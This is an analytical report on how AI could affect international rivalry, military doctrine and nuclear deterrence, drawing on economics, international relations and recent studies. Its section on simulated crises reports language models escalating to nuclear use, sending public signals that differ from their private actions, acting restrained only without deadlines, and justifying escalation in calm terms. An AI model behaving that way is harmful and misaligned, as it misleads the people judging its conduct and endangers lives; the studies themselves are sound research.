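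In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation for the gap between AI's progress in laboratories and its effects on the economy. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results someone can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

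AI may have advanced so quickly in programming because a test shows at once whether the code works. The weak links that limit growth may last longest where no such test exists, as in judging whether a hospital merger or a defence budget was right. Competition could still ease that limit in business, where a new firm built around AI can take customers from an old one that will not reorganise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform, and their argument is most persuasive for public institutions, because nobody can set up a rival tax office or planning authority to displace a slow one.

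## Whether a much larger economy weakens the motive to fight over shares

Two states dividing a fixed total have opposed interests, since one can gain only what the other loses. If the total were about to grow a thousandfold, they would also share an interest in making sure it did. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, argued that this shared interest would outweigh the rivalry. He calls outcomes in which every party gains a great deal "Paretotopia". The word combines "utopia" with the name of Vilfredo Pareto, the economist known for the idea of a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

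### Three totals

A later essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, describes three cases in which A and B each start with half of a total of 1, and A can either settle for half of the future total or try to take 90 per cent of it. If the total stays at 1, A can gain 0.4 only by taking it from B. If the total grows to 1.5, an equal split gives both more than they started with, but a successful grab would still cut B from 0.5 to 0.15. If it grows to 1,000, a successful grab would still leave B with 100, two hundred times what B started with.

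An extra thousand dollars means less to a millionaire than to a student. To allow for this, Drexler measures the value of a holding by its logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same amount (ln 2, or 0.69) to rich and poor. The last two columns of the table use this measure.

| Total | Equal half | 90 per cent | Advantage of 90 over 50 per cent | Gain from today's half to an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
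| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 0.59 | 6.91 |

The advantage of the larger share is ln(0.9/0.5), or ln 1.8, however large the total becomes. But the more the total grows, the smaller this advantage is relative to the gain from growth itself. When the total grows by half, taking the larger share is worth more than the growth, but when it grows a thousandfold, taking the larger share is worth only about a twelfth as much as the growth.

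Drexler concedes this in a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He compares the chance to go from $100,000 a year in spending to $200,000 with a choice between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives both doublings the same value, yet most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on a person's situation when they judge it, and he bases his argument on how the thousandfold total looks from today.

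Drexler is less careful in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes in a note that, under logarithmic utility, capturing a greater share of the gains has a diminishing marginal value when the gains are very large. But the value of a greater share rises as the gains grow. If two equal states keep what they have and divide only the growth, taking 90 per cent of it instead of half adds 0.24 to a state's utility when the total grows by half, and 0.59 when it grows a thousandfold.

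### What a failed grab costs

A state that could have both the economic growth and a larger share would take both. Abundance gives it a reason for restraint only if trying to take a larger share would put the growth at risk. This is the stronger part of Drexler's argument. "Greed brings risk", Drexler said, because an attempt to take nearly everything provokes a conflict that a fair offer would not.

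Let E be A's equal share, S its holding after a successful grab and F its holding after a failed one. Under logarithmic utility, a grab is worthwhile if its probability of success is greater than

ln(E/F) / ln(S/F)

Suppose failure leaves A with a tenth of its present holding, or 0.05. The grab is then worth attempting only if the risk of failure is below about 20 per cent with a fixed total, or about 6 per cent with a total a thousand times larger.

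Fear of the other side's greed makes a bigger difference. Suppose A expects B to take 90 per cent unless A moves first, so that A would get a tenth of the total by waiting, instead of half. With a fixed total, A should gamble if its chance of success is better than 24 per cent, but with the thousandfold total the chance would have to be better than 78 per cent, because even a tenth would make A rich. This result supports Drexler's argument, provided that A could keep its tenth.

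The thresholds depend heavily on what failure destroys. If a failed grab left A with a tenth of its equal share of the new total (50 out of 1,000), rather than a tenth of what it holds now, the threshold would again be 80 per cent. Abundance makes a state more cautious only if failure would also deprive it of the growth, as a nuclear war would. A failed attempt to corner the market in robots might bring a boycott and some years of ill will while the economy kept growing. The argument is therefore much stronger against war than against Davidson's route to dominance, in which a country outgrows the rest without attacking anyone.

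### How quickly wealth loses its value

The logarithm is a convenient choice, but nobody has shown that it describes governments. One alternative gives a holding q the value −1/q, so that extra wealth loses its value faster. Holding 90 per cent rather than 50 per cent is then worth 0.89 more when the total is 1, and 0.00089 more when the total is 1,000. This function fits the person in Drexler's footnote without appealing to where that person stands, because it makes the first doubling worth a thousand times as much as the second. At the other extreme, a government might value every unit equally, however much it already had.

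| Value of a holding q | Advantage of 90 over 50 per cent, total 1 | The same, total 1,000 | Success needed, total 1 | Success needed, total 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.4 | 400 | 53% | 56% |
| ln q | 0.59 | 0.59 | 80% | 94% |
| −1/q | 0.89 | 0.00089 | 95% | 99.996% |

Failure again leaves the state with a tenth of its present holding. In the bottom row, a state facing the thousandfold total would refuse a grab even if it had only one chance in 20,000 of failing. In the top row, the same state would attempt the grab at odds only slightly better than even, and abundance would hardly affect its decision.

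Household spending is probably near the lower rows, since people run out of things they badly want. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes a similar point about desires that people can fully satisfy, and adds that information goods, which one person can use without leaving less for another, will matter more. But governments also buy things for which there is no obvious point at which they would have enough. A movement that wanted as many worlds as possible to follow its creed would value the nine-hundredth unit about as much as the first.

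### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler's argument holds only if leaders face the whole expansion as, in effect, a single choice, and he admits that a series of small decisions is different. If the world economy grows at 3.5 per cent a year, which he gives as typical, a thousandfold increase takes two centuries, longer than any cabinet plans ahead. If it doubled every year, the same increase would take ten years, and a president who served two four-year terms would see the economy grow 256-fold.

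Even if the economy grew a thousandfold, governments would probably decide one budget or one crisis at a time. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. At each doubling, an equal split is worth 0.69 and the larger share still adds 0.59. If a failed grab leaves a state with a tenth of what it has at that moment, the grab needs an 84 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting, which is close to the 80 per cent for a fixed total. After five doublings a state is 32 times richer, and its officials compare the next offer with what it has by then, not with what it had at the start.

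This suggests that abundance restrains governments most during a fairly short period, after they come to believe in the growth but before much of it arrives. A treaty signed in that period could replace many small decisions with one large one. But a division that will last for generations is worth haggling over, and each side might hold out for better terms until the period ended. A larger future prize can also worsen the commitment problem, in which a state that expects to be stronger later cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain.

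### Goods that growth does not multiply

Some things that states want come in fixed supply. Only one country can be the most powerful or the most admired, however rich they all become. Drexler replies that growth could end poverty without changing the ranking. In his example, which he says he means seriously, the billionaires would build starships and the global poor would have "only" orbital spacecraft. This is a good answer to people who want what the rich have, but it does not help a government that wants to be first, because part of what that government wants is for its rival to fall.

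The supply of land is also fixed, even if the economy grows a thousandfold. In the same talk, Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd once everyone expected great abundance. That is plausible for fish and gas, but the governments involved also want sovereignty over the reefs and control of the shipping lanes, which growth would not make less scarce.

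*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses the border between China and India to distinguish the terms of a settlement from the benefits of reaching one, which people often confuse. In 1993 the two countries agreed to respect the existing line, which China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. China kept what it held, and India got less than it wanted. Any goodwill or trade that followed was a benefit of the agreement and did not change who had the land. On this view, abundance would increase the benefits of settling a dispute, perhaps enormously, and a government might give up a valley to get them, but losing the valley would still be a loss.

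Drexler accepts part of this. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that concern for status can limit agreement and calls the value people place on power over others "problematic". Such goals need separate treatment, because making everyone richer neither satisfies nor removes them.

### Relative gains and the use of force

Realists, a school of international relations theory, have a different reason to care about shares. No higher authority protects one state from another, so each must consider what a partner could later do with its larger gains. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco expressed this as

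U = V − k(W − V)

where V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them.

With logarithmic payoffs, the formula shows how strong this sensitivity must be to defeat Drexler's argument. Taking 90 per cent of today's total instead of half is worth 0.59 + 2.20k. An equal split of the thousandfold total is still worth 6.91, because it leaves no gap. Taking the larger share of today's total is therefore worth more only if k is above 2.9, which means that the state minds the gap almost three times as much as it values its own payoff. If k is above 2.4, a state would rather stay as it is than become two hundred times richer beside a rival with nine times as much. A moderate concern for relative gains therefore does not change the conclusion.

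But k may not be a fixed trait of a state. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced concern about relative gains to states' circumstances rather than their preferences. The states in its model care only about their own wealth. If the cost of war is low enough to make it a real option, a state that gains more from a deal can use the difference to attack its partner, so the partner refuses a deal that would have made it richer. If war costs too much, neither state can use a larger gain this way, and both accept the deal.

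This is the hardest objection to the Paretotopian argument, which is about how much states value wealth. The states in Powell's model refuse good deals without any change in how much they value it. If force depends on the ratio of the two economies, a state with 90 per cent of the total has the same nine-to-one advantage whether that total is 1 or 1,000. Growth helps only if the losses from war rise faster than the winner's gains. They may, since richer countries have more to lose in a long war. But if a sudden attack could capture the wealth intact, growth would strengthen the motive to attack, because there would be more to capture.

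How much this matters depends on whether B, the weaker state, could keep its tenth. Suppose B accepts 100 out of 1,000 but runs some risk that A will later use its lead to reduce B to a tenth of its present holding. Under logarithmic utility, B should prefer this to its present position if the risk is below 70 per cent. If utility is −1/q, the limit is 10 per cent. No defence ministry would accept a 70 per cent chance of ruin in return for prosperity in the meantime, so the logarithm seems a poor guide to how states value survival. Drexler writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". For security, he relies on defences that would protect even a much poorer state.

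Duncan Snidal offered realists a more optimistic answer. In his model, concern for relative gains matters less when there are many states, because a state that refuses a deal with one partner falls behind the others that keep making deals. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated this in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had used assumptions that avoided the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons states care about relative gains.

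Even if Snidal is right, his result is less reassuring about AI than about trade. Dozens of countries can sell one another cars, but if the United States and China held most of the world's advanced AI between them, each would have only one rival that mattered. In Snidal's model, concern over relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states.

### Leaders who do not share the gains

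All the calculations so far treat a state as one person with one bank balance, but the people who decide on war may see little of the national gain. A ruler who already has palaces and the best doctors would live much the same way in an economy a thousand times larger, but might die if a coup succeeded. If sharing AI's benefits meant giving up control over information or the army, such a ruler could reasonably prefer a poorer country.

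Growth would at least make it cheap to buy such people out, since one thousandth of the new total would equal today's entire economy. Drexler has this sort of bargain in mind when he says that policies should be acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor, and that planners must understand each group's concerns in its own terms. But a ruler who trades power for money also gives up the means to ensure that the payments continue. Payments would work better with generals and ministers who expected to stay in office under the new arrangements.

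### What past growth, trade and conquest can show

Some evidence suggests that wealth has made states more peaceful. Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) attributed the rarity of war between democracies to economic development, open capital markets and similar interests between governments, rather than to democracy itself. His account of development comes closest to Drexler's argument. As economies come to depend on skill and finance, land is worth less to an invader, so rich neighbours have less reason to fight over it. But wealth also pays for ships and aircraft, so Gartzke expected development to make conflict between distant countries more likely. This could apply to the United States and China, which are rich and far apart.

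Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, found serious problems in Gartzke's claim to have explained away the democratic peace. Gartzke's result depended partly on leaving out certain communist countries and everything before 1966, and partly on how he controlled for region. The omissions matter because capitalist and communist states confronted each other most dangerously in the early Cold War, which included the Korean War. Dafoe calls the democratic peace one of the most robust findings in international relations. If democracy accounts for it and markets do not, there is less reason to expect AI-driven growth to make the rivalry between the United States and China more peaceful, though Dafoe's critique does not show that wealth has no effect on war.

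Studies of conquest test the motive more directly. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless occupiers had profited from modern economies, contrary to a common assumption that skilled workers would resist or stop trying. Nazi Germany extracted huge sums from occupied western Europe. Brooks (1999) argued in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that the profits had since declined significantly in the most advanced countries, because companies had spread production across borders. An army that seizes a factory today may find that it makes one part of a product whose other parts come from five countries. The argument doesn't extend to oilfields or farmland, and governments also conquer for reasons that have little to do with profit, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows.

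AI could undo part of the change that Brooks describes. If robots and AI models did the work, an occupier would not need skilled workers to cooperate, and capturing a country that could make everything at home would give the occupier a complete industry. But a defender might wipe the models or disable the machines as it retreated, and a rival that could steal a copy of a model would not need to invade to get it. Nobody yet knows which effects would be larger, so the falling value of conquest since 1945 is weak evidence about a world in which machines do most of the work.

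There is also no historical example of growth like that Drexler describes. The world economy has grown more than tenfold since 1950, and the great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War, but they have had nuclear weapons throughout. The best single case may be China, whose economy grew roughly fortyfold in the four decades after 1978. China settled most of its land borders in those years and fought no major war after invading Vietnam in 1979, but it also built a much larger navy and turned disputed reefs in the South China Sea into military bases. In 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another on the border covered by the 1993 agreement, although both countries were several times richer than when they signed it.

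## How armed forces would be built and used

How AI changes armies will also affect whether disputes like the one between China and India become more dangerous. Military doctrine is the set of principles by which an armed force organises, trains and fights. It covers who may order a strike, how infantry and artillery support each other, and how much a commander should keep in reserve. Much of it is a response to scarcity. An air force with few pilots and expensive aircraft avoids missions that would lose many of either, and after a generation its officers may see this caution as common sense. If AI made pilots and aircraft plentiful, the caution would no longer be needed.

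### Four shortages behind present doctrine

Pilots and staff officers take years to train, so commanders protect them and governments cannot expand a skilled force quickly. Incremental AI change lets the same people do more. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in which AI and human planners drew up courses of action. The AI took less than a minute and reached 97 per cent viability, a measure of whether the plans could work with the fuel and forces available. The humans took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. But the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, the trial lasted only two weeks, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

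Richards and Arrington conclude that headquarters could shrink, which would make them easier to disperse and harder to detect. They warn that a very small staff might fail if it lost a section chief or its network connection. With far greater implementation capacity, a government could run as many copies of a machine planner or pilot as it could build hardware for. The size of its army would then depend much less on its population than on its factories and electricity supply. A lesson from one battle, or a mistake, could reach every machine the same night.

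Procurement is also slow. Governments order ships and aircraft years before delivery and expect them to serve for decades, so doctrine assumes that a country will fight the first months of a war with what it already has. AI that speeds up design work and contracts would not change this assumption. If a state could design and mass-produce new weapons within weeks, its existing forces would matter less than what its factories could make next, and satellites cannot count weapons that have not been built. No country is close to this. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that the United States would need alternatives to Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones, and that these alternatives do not yet exist.

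The third shortage is of precision weapons. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million and many cruise missiles cost more than $1 million, so commanders save them for valuable targets. Cheap drones have already made commanders less sparing. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones, by its own count, into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at bases far from the front. If guided weapons became as common as artillery shells, an enemy could afford to attack every lorry and generator, and an army would have to hide or defend all of them.

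Human decisions also take time. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, a targeting system from the company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that it helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the programme has since reached 5,000 in a day. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day (13,000 over 38 days), so the supply of targets had probably stopped limiting the bombing.

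Human review is harder to speed up. With 20 reviewers on duty round the clock, each of 1,000 daily targets could get 29 minutes of one person's attention. With 5,000 targets, each could get less than six minutes. An armed force could hire more reviewers, but in a fight between machines that react within seconds, even one minute per decision might be too long. Commanders would then have to approve rules instead of individual strikes, before anyone knew the circumstances in which those rules would apply.

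### RAND's four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), seven RAND researchers divide warfare into four contests and ask how AI would affect each. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains their reasoning.

On quantity against quality, they favour quantity. Their argument uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, in which a force's strength is

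qN²

where N is the number of aircraft and q is the lethality of each. Suppose one side has 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as any of the other side's 950 cheaper drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 902,500, so the drones win and about 300 of them survive. A threefold advantage in numbers cancels a ninefold advantage in quality. The researchers take nine to one from Germany's Me 262 jet of 1945 and America's propeller-driven Mustang, and think it is about as large an advantage as anyone could expect against a sophisticated rival.

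Building this kind of mass with crewed aircraft is expensive. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. According to an estimate given by ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the better aircraft cost as much as a J-20, three times as many robotic fighters would cost 64 per cent as much. Equal spending would buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, so the better aircraft would have to be 22 times as lethal (4.7²) to justify its price.

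The result depends on the square law, which assumes that every aircraft can find and aim at an enemy. If aircraft meet one at a time, or fire into an area without seeing their targets, Lanchester's linear law fits better, and strength is qN.

| Model | 300 better aircraft | 950 cheaper aircraft | Lethality that justifies a price 4.7 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 810,000 | 902,500 | 22 |
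| Linear law | 2,700 | 950 | 4.7 |

Under the linear law the better aircraft win easily, and a ninefold advantage in lethality more than justifies their price.

Which law fits better depends partly on the second contest, between hiding and finding. Many people expect the finders to win. Christian Brose of the arms company Anduril has written that hiding will be "far more difficult, if not impossible" in a world full of sensors (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026)). The RAND researchers disagree and expect "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal real units to add confusion. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks suggested that armies could also add signs of forgery to their genuine signals, so that an enemy could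 not learn what a real one looked like.

The researchers point out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. This supports their view less than it seems to, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a finder that is right nine times in ten may still win the battle. A better argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information its sensors never collected. But if hiding does become easier, aimed fire becomes harder and battles move closer to the linear law, so RAND's second judgement weakens its first.

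The researchers expect AI to change little about how centralised military command is. Under "mission command", which many Western armies use, senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. The researchers think this arrangement will last, rather than give way to a single machine general or independent swarms, because front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not. Smarter machines at both levels do not remove that difference. Much better communications could, but an enemy can jam them.

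They are most optimistic about cyber defence. An attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of it. If AI writes software with far fewer flaws, attackers will have fewer to exploit. But the AI systems also become targets, and whoever takes over a network's AI security monitor may control the whole network.

The researchers advise the US military to look for ways to use mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. They examine what happens when brainpower stops being scarce, but abundant brainpower is only part of what Drexler means by implementation capacity. If production also became abundant on both sides, each side could match the other's numbers, and quality would again decide the outcome.

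### A century of military science in ten years

Equipment can also become obsolete because science moves on. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes one field of military research advance ten times faster. By 2040 that field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. The paper's example is submarine detection, but any weapon with a long development time could become obsolete in this way.

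A fighter that takes 12 years to develop and stays in service for 30 is 12 years behind current science when the first aircraft is delivered and 42 years behind when the last one retires. If science moved ten times faster, the first aircraft would be behind by the equivalent of 120 years of progress at today's pace. To keep that gap to the equivalent of 12 years, developers would have to finish the design in a little over 14 months.

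In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe defence planning as keeping weapons programmes in step with science. They argue that AI will break this link, and give examples from civilian research. AI has identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, for instance, which would have taken researchers more than a century to find at the old rate of about 2,500 a year. However, someone still has to make each compound and find a use for it before it can become armour.

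They also describe how AI could change the economics of research. In their example, half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea for breaking a code each year, at a cost of about a million dollars. AI could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Each attempt would cost about 30 cents, so it would be worth making even with a three-millionth of the human team's chance of success. This works only where answers are cheap to check, as in code-breaking and, in their view, the design of shaped charges (explosives that penetrate armour). It would not work for new ways of organising an army, because nobody can cheaply check whether they would succeed in war.

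Pruet and colleagues do not predict whether or when the tenfold acceleration will come. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by getting good predictions out of wrong theories.

Even very fast science makes a fleet obsolete only when a rival builds something that exploits the new science, and the rival's shipyards may be slow too. The first systems to become obsolete would probably be those that software alone can defeat, such as codes, jammers, and the shapes and coatings that hide aircraft from existing radars. A government might respond by buying equipment in small batches with replaceable electronics and spending more on factories that can switch products. It would then have fewer weapons ready at any moment, which would be a mistake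 if science never sped up.

### Measure, countermeasure and prediction

Opponents adapt to each other's weapons. Chinese troops already train in "counter-AI warfare", according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). They change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed false data into an opponent's systems, and practise spotting their own machines' errors. A rival that knew about the disguises could retrain its AI on the disguised vehicles, and the Chinese army would then need new disguises.

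AI could speed up each round, so a war would contain more rounds. Suppose that each round shifts the military balance by a factor of 1.5, and that either side is equally likely to gain. The balance would typically have shifted toward one side by a factor of a little over two after four rounds, and about 13 after 40. Even a planner who had estimated the starting balance perfectly would know very little about how the longer war would end.

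The calculation assumes that gains accumulate. If each countermeasure only cancels the previous measure, the balance keeps returning to where it started, and faster rounds do not make the war harder to predict. Both patterns occur in practice. A new jammer may work only until the enemy changes frequency, but if the enemy loses its air defences before then, the change will not restore them. The war is hardest to predict when a brief advantage lets one side destroy something the other cannot quickly replace. Greater implementation capacity would speed up replacement, but it would also let a side do more damage while its advantage lasted.

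Small improvements in planning can make no difference for a long time, until one more suddenly brings a large advantage. This can happen because of what Pruet and colleagues call military "traps", moves that look attractive until someone thinks far enough ahead. Suppose an army abandons a port so that the enemy will route its supplies through it, then mines the channel six decisions later. An enemy planner who looks four decisions ahead takes the port, while one who looks seven ahead leaves it alone.

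Secrecy makes all this harder to forecast, because governments have little information about rival forces even before a war begins. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) finds that the Chinese army has made AI a priority, but that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far it has integrated AI into its forces. This already weakens the common assumption that governments can estimate a rival's strength years ahead.

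### Whether armed forces could adapt

The political scientist Stephen Biddle makes the best-known argument that technology matters less in war than people think. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, has been the decisive factor in land warfare since about 1918. Armies that disperse, use cover, combine infantry with artillery and defend in depth can survive very lethal weapons, while armies that fail to do so take very heavy losses.

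In two of his cases, numbers and equipment are poor guides to the result. In March 1918, German troops with few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers broke through British trench lines. In July 1944, a British attack near Caen stalled against a deep German defence, despite having far more tanks than the defenders and control of the air. On this view, drones are one more reason to take cover, and an army that already takes cover well has less to fear from them.

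The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether an organisation adopts a military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organisation must change to use it. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies went further in reorganising their fleets around them. Suicide bombing costs little, yet long-established militant groups were often slower to adopt it than new ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on "the assimilation process", because new capabilities are no use to a force that cannot absorb them.

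American experience in 2026 supports them so far. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the air strikes on Iran but brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. Drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. The Pentagon has ordered its forces to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They expect adoption to stay limited to a few early offices unless the Pentagon builds up its staff, rules and infrastructure.

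All this evidence comes from organisations in which people do the adapting. If AI did it, Biddle's and Horowitz's findings would fare differently.

Biddle's argument that force employment decides battles would mostly survive. Few armies master dispersal and combined arms, partly because they are hard to teach to hundreds of thousands of frightened people. Robots could receive these skills as a software update, so every unit could be as skilled as the best one. The difference between a good army and a bad one would then lie in their programs, which a rival might steal. A state would also need a way to test in peacetime which program was better. A simulator is only as accurate as its designers' guesses about the enemy, and the Nellis exercise measured whether plans were viable, not whether they would win.

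AI would reduce one of Horowitz's two obstacles, the cost of equipment, more than the other, the need to reorganise. Greater implementation capacity would make equipment cheaper. AI could also help with reorganisation by writing the manuals, redesigning the supply system and working out which units to merge, but it could not close a fighter wing or move money from the navy to the air force without being given the authority. As long as officers and legislators make those decisions, an armed force can reorganise only as fast as they approve the changes.

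War might force them to agree. Steckler expects a total war against a rival such as China to remove most barriers to military AI, but not all, because a country cannot build new factories and supply chains overnight. Radical implementation capacity would reduce this remaining barrier more than any other. The case for continuity is therefore strongest for peacetime and small wars, which supplied all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 about American forces, and weakest for a long war between highly automated economies. A government that assumed continuity until such a war began might find that its opponent had reorganised first.

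### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

If commanders hand decisions to AI because people are too slow, it matters how AI behaves in a crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

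In every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and informed only that model.

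| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced when they were higher.

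GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because they exploited its restraint, so tests without a deadline would have made it look safe. With a time limit, it won six of eight games. In one of these, it kept to low-level actions for 18 turns, then launched a broad nuclear campaign that an accident turned into all-out war.

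Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a single game changes a percentage in the table by about seven points. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes their separate effect hard to isolate. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have come from models following their assigned role. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no people played the same games for comparison. The models are now several generations old.

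A second study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), did have human players. It gave six models the same briefings and options as students in four simulations, covering the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same option as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. The menus offered three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices about as often.

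The models in this study explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, and gave few hostile reasons. Yet every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. An officer who read only the explanations might not have noticed the escalation.

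## Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

An army of robots might destroy all of a small country's tanks and aircraft, but invading would still be reckless if that country could destroy some of the invader's cities in return. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, uses North Korea to make this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its wealth. Without nuclear weapons, it would need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power, but with them it can deter an invasion on its own. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not persuaded North Korea to disarm.

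A country with nuclear missiles can strike an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon therefore compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may accept more risk if it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for survival usually does.

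Nuclear deterrence limits what a country could gain by outgrowing the rest of the world, as Davidson imagines. With 90 per cent of world output, it could dominate markets and perhaps seize disputed land that a nuclear rival did not greatly value. It could not safely march on the rival's capital while the rival had a second-strike capability. AI could remove this limit by destroying that capability, so any account in which AI radically changes the balance of power has to explain what happens to second-strike forces.

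Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined this question in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article and explained their reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They describe three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. A state could destroy all the rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), shoot down whatever missiles survived, or stop the rival from giving the order to launch.

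### The odds of finding every submarine

Missile submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. Suppose ten are at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is about 35 per cent.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |
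| 0.999 | 99% | 0.01 |

To be 99 per cent confident of finding all ten of a rival's submarines, an attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one, and must then sink them all within minutes. Winter-Levy says that a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic. If the rival also had 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker had the same chance of finding each of those, the chance of finding all 110 targets would fall to about 90 per cent.

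These figures assume that each submarine is detected independently of the others, which a single breakthrough in sensing could make false. Suppose a new sensor has a 90 per cent chance of revealing every submarine and a 10 per cent chance of revealing none. The chance of finding any particular boat is still 90 per cent, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 35 to 90 per cent. Adding ten more boats would cut the chance of finding them all to 12 per cent if detections were independent, but would leave it at 90 per cent with the new sensor.

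The attacker would still miss one boat on average, but it would now face a 10 per cent chance that the whole fleet survived. A cautious government might find that no more attractive. Although it could not rehearse a first strike, it could reduce its doubts about part of the search by trying the sensor on its own submarines and by checking whether the foreign boats it tracked returned to port when expected.

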